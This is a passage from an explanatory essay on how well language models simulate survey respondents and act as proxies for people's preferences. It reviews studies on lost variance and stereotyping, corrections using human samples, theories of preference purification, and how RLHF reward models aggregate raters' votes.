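| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Everything else | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variation is close to the human total, but most of it came from the persona, whereas most of the variation between real people came from things the persona didn't cover. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's did, so a simulated sample doesn't always have too little variance.

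The models relied heavily on whichever attribute sounded most like the question. For example, when GPT-5-mini answered whether children should learn obedience, the persona's concern for following rules accounted for about two-thirds of the predictable variation. Real people can follow rules and still want their children to question authority. The variation due to the persona was also larger than the total variation in people's answers to that question.

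Suchecki and Florès also asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the personas, and its answers varied somewhat between runs, with a variance of 0.098. That is only 12% of the 0.808 variance in people's answers that the persona didn't explain. It is also the wrong kind of variation, because a simulated person whose answer changes between runs is not the same as two people who firmly disagree.

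Noise in the human answers can't fully explain why people were less predictable than GPT-5-mini. If people answered partly at random, their answers would be harder to predict from any description. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the gap, about twice its share in Twin-2K-500.

Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of what the model removed. If noise also made up 39% of the variance in the European answers, and the total variance of people's answers is set to 1, about 0.19 would come from the persona, 0.42 from other lasting differences and 0.39 from noise. On the same scale, the figures for GPT-5-mini would be about 0.47, 0.05 and 0.10. The model would have removed most of the noise and an even larger share of the lasting differences not in the persona, and more than doubled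 the variance from the persona. These numbers are only illustrative because the two surveys asked different questions.

This behaviour resembles Goldberg's equations, which turned a clinician's habits into a consistent rule and came closer to the correct diagnosis than the clinician did. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for each profile (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than real people's answers did (0.44). But a survey, unlike a diagnosis, has no correct answer that people are trying to reach. The simulated answers correlated with the actual respondents' answers at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for a regression fitted to human answers.

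Exaggerated group differences can be worse than missing ones for someone choosing whom to target with a product or campaign. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four Claude and Llama models with the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Across the two surveys, the models exaggerated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four, and their answers pointed to the wrong group in at least half the cases. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

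### Adding noise doesn't restore individuals

Making the model more random is an obvious remedy for answers that are too uniform. Bang, Kim and Min tested this in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), with models answering as Americans of different political parties. The simulated people were too consistent in their ideology. Their opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples.

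Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes all weakened these correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent from one time to the next. In a survey that people answered twice, ten days apart, a Qwen model using the best versions of these remedies reached only 33 to 59% of the human retest reliability. The simulated people would appear to change their opinions about twice as much as real people between two interviews.

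Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting quirks. They randomly chose how closely the person follows politics, which values matter most to them, and which subjects they disagree with their party on. They then sharpened the answers so that the person would give the same ones when asked again, and adjusted the totals to match published survey results. The Qwen model reached 95% of the human retest reliability. The correlations between the simulated opinions were much closer to the human ones than those from equally consistent simulations without the quirks, but still not within the range of two human samples.

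This can make a simulated public behave more like a real one, which is useful for testing a questionnaire. It can't show what any particular voter thinks, because the quirks are drawn at random. A simulated Ana might have a lasting dislike of coriander whether or not the real Ana does.

### Simulations based on interviews

The best evidence that models can reproduce individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated these two weeks later. A model then received each person's interview and answered the survey questions in their place.

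The first version of the study became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for research on AI copies of people, explains that this figure was the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the simulations got right. Simulations given only demographic information reached about 70% on the same measure.

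Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is sensible, because no model should have to predict noise. But a model can score high without distinguishing between people, because many survey questions have a popular answer and always guessing it will often be right. In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that guessing each question's mean answer reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, while the model reached only 89.0%.

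Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and now report the most common answer as a baseline. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers correct | Share of retest accuracy | Progress from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
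| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The objection seriously undermines the case for demographic personas, which did barely better than guessing the most common answer. Much of the case for interviews still holds. Given an interview and survey answers, the model closed two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers.

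That looks much better than the tenth that Ahn and colleagues found, and only part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. On questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real opinions, compared with 0.76 between the same people's opinions two weeks apart. In Twin-2K-500, the correlation was about 0.23 after subtracting the item means. Claude Opus 5.5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, but the information in the prompts probably matters at least as much. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. This fits the Twin-2K-500 finding that the model did best on questions close to what the persona covered.

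The spread of the answers supports a similar conclusion. When the model was given only demographics, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of the human one, and with interviews and surveys it was 87%. Park and colleagues count the remaining shortfall as a distortion, but it may be about what removing noise would produce. If the retest correlation of 0.76 is the stable share of the variance, a model that removed only noise would have a standard deviation of √0.76, or 87%, of the human one. The copy is still imperfect, because such a model's answers would also have a correlation of 0.87 with people's, and the actual correlation was 0.64.

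Knowing people's opinions did not help predict what they did with money. In five economic games with real payments, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later.

The simulations also exaggerated experimental effects. Psychologists often express an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so too little variation in a sample makes the same difference look larger. Across five experiments, effects were typically 8.2 times as large as in people when the simulations used demographic personas, and 4.9 times as large when they used interviews and surveys. In one experiment, people showed no reliable effect, but the demographic simulations did. A researcher could therefore find a large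 framing effect in simulated respondents where people have a small one, even if the model had inherited no extra bias.

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, and it predicted 75.2% of the answers correctly. The model had trained on other people's answers to the same questions, which may explain why fine-tuning worked here but failed in the Megastudy, where the questions were new. Ahn and colleagues saw the same contrast in SocSci210, where one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of individual differences in the studies it had trained on and 0.7% in the others.

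### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A model's average error is easier to correct than its errors about individuals. One method, prediction-powered inference, uses a small sample of people to estimate the average error, then subtracts it from the result of a large simulation.

Suppose a model simulates a large population and 70% of the simulated people support a new tax. A researcher then asks a random sample of the real population. In this sample, 58% of people support the tax, while the model, answering as the same people, gives 69%. The model's estimated error is 11 points, so

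corrected estimate = 70 − (69 − 58) = 59%

The result is 59% rather than 58% because the model predicts slightly more support in the whole population than in the sample, which suggests the sample happened to include a few too many opponents. The method works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the sample is random and the researcher uses the same model and prompt throughout. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Krsteski and colleagues that combines prompting or fine-tuning with a correction from human data to reduce bias in population estimates.

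The correction removes bias from the average, but it can make the estimate more or less precise. Suppose the sample contains 400 people and the simulation is so large that its sampling error is negligible. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 2.5 points |
| Corrected, if the model's only mistake is to turn 11% of people from "no" to "yes" | 1.6 points |
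| Corrected, if the model's answers are unrelated to each person's own | 3.4 points |

In the last case, the researcher would have gotten a better estimate without the model. A model that doesn't predict how people differ adds its own variation to the estimate without explaining any of theirs. So how accurately a model predicts individuals matters even to a researcher who only wants an average.

The researcher can avoid this loss by giving the model less weight:

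corrected estimate = 58 + w × (70 − 69)

A weight of 1 gives the 59% above, and a weight of 0 gives the human sample's 58%. The best weight is the correlation between the model's answers and people's, multiplied by the human standard deviation and divided by the model's. With that weight, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what it would be without the model, where r is the correlation. At Gemini's correlation of 0.28 in the European survey, 400 people would give an estimate as precise as about 430 would without the model. At the 0.64 that Park and colleagues estimate, they would match about 680. The 680 is optimistic because 0.64 is the correlation with people's underlying opinions, not their recorded answers. The model in that study also had an interview and survey answers for each person, and the researcher would need the same for everyone in the large simulation.

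The 11-point correction applies only to that model and that question. In the European survey, Gemini's simulated respondents trusted other people less than the real ones did, and GPT-5-mini's trusted them more. Both models overstated people's interest in politics and understated their support for teaching children obedience. A researcher who wants to correct a model's answers to a new question therefore has to ask real people that question first.

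Groups need their own corrections too. Suppose the sample in the tax example has equal numbers of young and old people. The model gives 89% support among the young and 49% among the old, while the real figures are 60% and 56%. Subtracting 11 points from both gives 78% and 38%, which makes the average right but leaves each group's estimate off by 18 points. A separate human sample for each group would fix the group estimates but not the predictions for individuals, because knowing that the model overstates support by 11 points doesn't identify which of its simulated supporters correspond to people who oppose the tax.

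## Which preferences a proxy should reproduce

Whether a model used as a proxy should reproduce people's biases depends on whether it is predicting their choices or making choices for them. A shop that wants to know how customers will react to a price needs a model that reproduces their biases, but a customer who lets a model do the shopping may want one that doesn't.

### Predicting a choice and making one

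A 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, described in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), shows how these two jobs can conflict. One group of students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. The researchers gave another group the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same amounts. Both groups had the same options, since every student would leave with either a mug or money. But the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who sold.

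A model that predicts the students' behaviour has to use both valuations. Now suppose a model acts for one student who has both valuations, and the amount on offer is $5. If it copies her, it keeps the mug when she already has it and takes the money when she doesn't. If it uses a single value for the mug, it makes the same choice in both situations, and in one of them that choice differs from hers. No single rule can both copy her choices and treat the two situations alike, so someone has to specify which the model should do.

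*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests based on human experiments, also distinguishes imitating a person from pursuing a goal. It tests the second with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect everyone else to be perfectly rational would all pick 0. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people most often reason only one or two steps ahead, and so pick about 33 or 22. If the average is 30, the best number is 20, and a model that picks 0 will probably lose. A model that plays for someone should therefore predict the other players' errors without repeating that person's own.

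### Kahneman's noise-free chooser

At a conference on the economics of AI in September 2017, Kahneman supported letting a program choose on someone's behalf. Another speaker had suggested that evaluating outcomes might remain a human task. Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, replied that people are very noisy and respond differently when they see the same thing twice. He argued that a program that observed someone's choices would "make better choices for the individual" because it would be free of noise.

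His evidence was that equations fitted to clinicians' judgments beat the clinicians. He took this to mean that noise, not bias, is one of the major limits on human performance, and that most human errors are better viewed as random. He concluded that algorithms should replace people wherever possible, and that elsewhere people should work more like algorithms, with regular procedures and more discipline. He also predicted that robots would be wiser than people because they would frame decisions more broadly.

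The argument works well if people choose noisily but without bias. A standard model of such choices is

chance of choosing A = e<sup>U(A)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>U(A)</sup> + e<sup>U(B)</sup>)

where U is how much the person values each option. If someone chooses A 70% of the time, A is worth ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, more to them than B. A program that always chose A would avoid the 30% of choices that go wrong and gain an average of 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25, per choice. If the person chose A only 51% of the time, the gain would be just 0.02, because the options would be worth almost the same.

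People's choices can vary for reasons, but this model treats all of the variation as error. Someone who alternates between two restaurants may like variety. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. A program that always ordered the snack a worker chose most often would reproduce either the preference the worker had when hungry or the one they had when full.

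Kahneman's argument also assumes that a person's usual choice is what they want. But a preference, unlike a diagnosis, can't be checked against an independent correct answer. If someone is trying to stop smoking but buys cigarettes nine days out of ten, a noise-free program would buy them every day. In the mug example, the average depends on how often the program encounters each situation. It is $5.12 if the student sells as often as she chooses, and $6.12 if she sells three times as often as she chooses.

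Finally, bias has to matter less than noise. Suppose one person faces many choices like the disease problem, half described as lives saved and half as deaths. Under each description, the person picks the certain option at the same rate as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. The table compares this person with two noise-free programs.

| Who chooses | Certain option, lives saved | Certain option, deaths | Correct if the person really wants the certain option | Correct if the person really wants the gamble |
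|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 72% | 22% | 47% | 53% |
| Program that follows the usual choice under each wording | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Program that follows the usual choice overall | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Removing the noise under each wording doubles the framing effect, as sharpening does, and barely changes how often the person gets what they want. The program that ignores the wording has no framing effect, but it always gambles because the person chose the gamble 53% of the time. If 60% of the problems had mentioned lives saved, the person would have chosen the certain option 52% of the time, and the program would always have chosen that instead.

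The broad framing that Kahneman expected would also have to come from a source other than the person's choices, because a program that learned only from someone who judges each gamble in isolation would learn to do the same.

### Models that expect people to be rational

If a language model has lost some human biases, it may be better at choosing for people but worse at predicting them. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predicted what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The models gave their predictions either directly or after writing out the models' reasoning.

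The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with people's choices and with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. Claude 3 Opus made predictions only with reasoning.

| Model | People's choices, direct | People's choices, reasoning | Expected value, direct | Expected value, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
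| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value, so when GPT-4o used reasoning, it predicted far more rational choices than people really made. Results were similar when the models predicted what share of people would choose each gamble, or chose as if they were participants. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

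Without reasoning, the predictions didn't accurately reproduce human bias either. GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers were best described as a mixture of weighing probabilities correctly and ignoring them.

Reasoning improved the correlations with people's choices but increased the average squared error in three of the four models tested with and without it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. With reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, so they predicted that everyone would choose the same gamble. If 70% of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100% correctly identifies the more popular gamble but has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. A model needs to reproduce people's disagreement to predict what share of them will choose each gamble.

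The human correlation of 0.48 is also relevant to Kahneman's claim that most errors are random. If people made only random mistakes, and the share who chose the better gamble was spread evenly between 50% and 100% across problems, the correlation would be about 0.87. The observed figure is lower, which suggests that people depart from expected value in similar ways, though many nearly equal gambles would also lower the correlation. Some of these departures may be a reasonable dislike of risk rather than bias.

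Liu and colleagues then had the models infer preferences from choices. In an experiment by Jern and colleagues (2017), people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet alone over a pair of others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was available. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes the chooser is rational. The correlation with people's ranking was 0.87 when the items were electric shocks, which people also found harder to rank rationally.

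People thus interpret one another's choices as if everyone were rational, even though they don't choose rationally themselves. The models matched these expectations better than they matched people's actual behaviour, which may be why simulated people seem convincing. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes many mistakes from books and articles before a model learns from them. If so, the training text contains less bias than human behaviour does.

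The researchers propose training separate models, one to behave like people and one to meet people's expectations. They suspect that learning from written examples favours the first, and learning from ratings the second. They didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so the study can't show whether models overestimate human rationality more than people do. Earlier research suggests that people also overestimate it, expecting others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are.

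### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the prediction test on current ones. More recent experiments have mostly asked models to make their own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave variations on three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with always taking the higher expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for ordinary chat models and 0.14 for people. The correlation for people was probably so low because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to take the higher expected payoff.

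None of the leading models chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with people's, and the reasoning models were further away. Training in mathematics seems to explain much of the difference, since the choices of a mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B were far closer to expected value than those of the general version. Similarly, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains when the prompt gives no other instructions. That behaviour suits a proxy meant to maximise someone's money, but not one meant to respect their dislike of risk.

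Models can also be more rational than people on average without being more rational on every task. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models repeated experiments on business decisions, including one in which people forecast demand from past sales. When demand was stable, people moved their forecasts 59% of the way towards the latest sales figure, although the best response was not to move them at all. When demand was unstable, they moved their forecasts 89% of the way, and the best response was 94%. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so they were more rational when demand was stable and less rational when it was unstable.

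Models can reproduce a bias when asked to imitate particular people. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make a decision, such as whether to stay at one college or take a job at another. People favoured whichever option the chatbot described as their current one. Models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced this preference when given each participant's demographics and conversation. But the scenarios come from a classic study of status quo bias, so the models may have learned the expected result from their training data.

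A model that chooses for someone can also add its own biases. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt described the purchase as pleasurable rather than practical. Using larger models or reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect.

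Some of these descriptions give the model a reason to spend more. For example, a buyer who calls a purchase a treat probably wants something nicer. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account also raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, but this effect is harder to defend because the buyer could keep any unspent balance either way.

These effects went in the same direction as in people, but the pattern behind them was often different. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that a pleasurable setting makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. Someone who uses such a model to shop could therefore get choices that reflect neither their own biases nor a neutral judgment.

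### Whether a true preference lies beneath the bias

Designers who want a proxy to leave out human biases need to know which preferences would remain. Many behavioural economists assume that people have consistent underlying preferences, which their errors distort. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification". In Thaler and Sunstein's version, a person's true preference is what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

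Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The method fits a model of the patient that includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then removes both before the doctor chooses.

Suppose the patient weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and an operation has an even chance of adding ten healthy months or costing six. Leaving probability distortions aside, the fitted model gives

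0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 6 = −1.75

so it predicts that the patient would refuse. With the loss aversion removed, the value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +2, and the doctor operates. One model can do both jobs here because the doctor can set the weight on losses to 2.25 for a prediction and to 1 for a decision. But the corrected model consents to an operation the patient would have turned down. This respects the patient's wishes only if the extra weight on losses is a mistake and not something the patient cares about.

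Infante and colleagues object that this approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists describe the shell in detail but don't explain how the agent inside forms its preferences. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control.

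SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but he may have no formula for weighing one against the other. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he can follow his inclination and take whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of logic. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do, even though he makes no errors. In that case, Joe would have no hidden preference between cake and fruit to recover.

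Even if a rational person must always have a definite ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one where his reasons ran out, and nobody could discover it by studying Joe. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and someone picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, a proxy can safely correct this, since the price gives an objective ranking.

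Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, so it doesn't have to explain how a flawless reasoner inside Joe would think. But consistency alone doesn't determine the value of the mug. The student would be consistent if she valued it at the same amount in both situations, whether that was $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

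### Counting only choices that hold across frames

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of hidden preferences by ranking options only where choices agree. Their central rule is

x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available

The rule covers every relevant way of presenting the choice. If a student values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the rule ranks the mug above $2 and below $8, but doesn't rank it against $5. It also doesn't rank the two programmes in the disease problem for someone whose choice between them changes with the wording.

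To apply this rule, a proxy must decide which features belong to the option and which belong only to its presentation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what changes when someone else makes the choice. A red car is still red if another person chooses it, so its colour belongs to the car. An anchor affects the buyer's choice but not the car, so it counts as part of the presentation.

The ranking provably never runs in a circle, so at least one option in any finite set has nothing ranked above it. The rule also never contradicts a choice the person made in a relevant situation, and no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options. Leaving some pairs unranked is useful in a proxy, which could sell the mug at $8, keep it at $2 and ask the student at $5. But asking doesn't fully solve the problem, since the student may answer "Would you sell it?" and "Would you rather have the money?"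 differently.

Noise also makes the rule hard to apply. The rule ranks the mug above $2 only if the student never takes $2 over the mug, so a single mistaken choice would remove that ranking. Applied literally, the rule would rank nothing for someone who makes occasional mistakes on every choice. A proxy would first have to remove the noise under each presentation, as Kahneman suggested, and then look for rankings that hold across presentations.

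Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to leave out choices made under misleading or confusing conditions, which makes the ranking more complete, but someone must decide which conditions count. For example, a person may plan a healthy lunch the day before and change their mind when lunch arrives. One could ignore the later choice as a lapse of self-control, or ignore the plan on the grounds that people properly appreciate pleasure only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices alone can't determine which one to ignore.

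### Goals and errors that behaviour can't separate

More data might seem to be the answer, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of behaviour wouldn't be enough. They describe a person as a goal plus a planner. The goal, R, gives a value to every action in every situation, and the planner turns the goal into behaviour:

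planner(R) = behaviour

The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including the biases. An observer has to infer both the goal and the planner from behaviour alone. Suppose Joe always takes cake instead of fruit, wherever the cake is on the counter. At least three descriptions of his goal and planner fit this behaviour.

| Description of Joe | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How Joe chooses | What Joe takes | What would serve Joe best |
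|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal R | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Cake | Cake |
| Perfectly perverse, with goal −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Cake | Fruit |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule of taking cake | Cake | Either |

Reversing both the goal and the planner cancels out, so the rational Joe and the perverse Joe behave identically in every situation. The Joe with no goal behaves the same way too, if his fixed rule covers every situation. The same construction works for any behaviour, and any goal can fit that behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

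Suppose cake and fruit can each be worth anything from −1 to 1. If cake is worth −1 and fruit 1, a proxy that always brings cake falls 2 short of the best result. Tossing a coin limits the expected shortfall to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. More generally, without assumptions about the person's rationality, every strategy risks at least half of the worst possible loss, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work.

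Simplicity gives little reason to reject the perverse Joe, even though he seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and a program for the perverse Joe needs only two more minus signs than one for the rational Joe. All three descriptions in the table are therefore about as simple as a description of Joe's behaviour can be.

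A realistic description of a person is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, including why anchoring affects what someone will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then count against the realistic description. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the proof shows that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite in any reasonable programming language.

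Their less artificial example is a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Her call is consistent with either goal, even though the two are opposites in this hand.

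Looking inside Alice's head could help, because the first Alice considers the cards and the second considers Bob's manner. But an observer would still need to know which brain processes represent the cards and which represent Bob. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help in practice, but only if the observer already assumes she pursues her goals fairly sensibly.

The mug experiment has the same structure. The student may value the mug at $7.12 and make a mistake when choosing, value it at $3.12 and make a mistake when selling, or have no fixed value for it. A longer record of her choices in the two situations wouldn't show which of these is true.

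### Adding assumptions about human error

The usual reply is to make assumptions about how people go wrong. The simplest assumption is that their choices are noisy but unbiased, as in the model that supported Kahneman's argument. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed that this can fail, because a program that models all errors as random will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. They instead gave a program a list of possible biases, such as short-sighted planning and excessive impatience, and had it infer a person's biases and preferences together.

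Suppose someone values a doughnut at 6 and a healthy lunch at 10. Lunch comes an hour after they pass the doughnut shop, and a reward that is t hours away feels worth its value divided by 1 + t. An hour before they reach the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the lunch 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3, so they plan to have lunch. At the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the lunch 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so they buy the doughnut. If this happens every day, a program that allows only for noise will conclude from the purchases that the person prefers doughnuts. A program that allows for impatience can explain both the plan and the purchase, and infer that the person values lunch more.

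The method yields this conclusion because its designers classed impatience as an error. Someone whose tastes really changed at the sight of a doughnut would behave the same way. The method helps when people agree on what counts as a mistake, but it can't produce that agreement.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to assume less by having a program learn the planner instead of choosing from a list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work promising. The program still needs a starting point. In one version, it begins with a planner that is close to rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Starting there rules out the perverse Joe, who is far from rational, but it may not help with the mug, since a fairly rational person could hold either value. In the other version, the program learns the planner from examples in which the goal is already known. Such examples are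 easier to find in a game than in someone's decisions about health or money.

A wrong assumption about how people err can be worse than none, because a program that relies on it may make disastrous decisions with great confidence. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Their views differ across cultures, and the same person can give different answers when the questions come in a different order. A designer who chooses the assumptions is therefore partly deciding what the user wants.

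Yet people often agree about what someone else wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Language models may have picked up some of these assumptions from human writing, since GPT-4o interpreted other people's choices almost exactly as people do. But in that experiment, GPT-4o and people shared the assumption that the chooser is nearly rational. A model relying on that assumption would infer that the student values the mug at more than $5 after she refuses to sell it, and at less than $5 after she chooses the money.

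## Models standing in for human raters in training

Developers who train an assistant on people's ratings also have to infer what people want from their choices. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict the raters' picks. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. Other language models now make many of the comparisons in place of people.

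### Turning comparisons into a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If answers A and B have equal scores, each should win half the time. If A's score is 1 point higher, A should win 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. If A and B are the only answers and 80% of raters pick A, A's score will be higher by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39.

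This applies the previous section's formula for one noisy chooser to a crowd. A's lead is 1.39 whether every rater picks A 80% of the time or 80% of raters always pick A and 20% always pick B. The votes for B are noise in the first case and the settled view of a minority in the second, but the reward model can't distinguish the two. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on this problem, that many developers go further and replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which removes any record of disagreement from the reward model's training data.

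### Two groups who want opposite things

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose an answer that mentions the grant and one that leaves it out bring the following benefits.

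| Answer | Well-off students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 4 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Leaves it out | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Mentioning the grant does far more good on average, but 80% of the students' votes favor leaving it out, which gives that answer a lead of 1.39. Suppose the assistant initially gives each answer half the time. Under the training formula from the second section, it leaves the grant out 80% of the time when β, the strength of the penalty for changing the model, is 1, which matches the students' split. That share rises to 94% when β is 0.5 and to 99.6% when β is 0.25.

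The low-income minority would still lose if the students' own choices were noisy. If each student followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the benefits in the table as scores, the well-off students would choose to leave the grant out only 73% of the time, because they barely care. The low-income students would almost never choose it. Leaving the grant out would still get 58% of the votes, because each student gets one vote per comparison, however much they care.

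### The score as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two answers, the score ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that doesn't always agree with the majority. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

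Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

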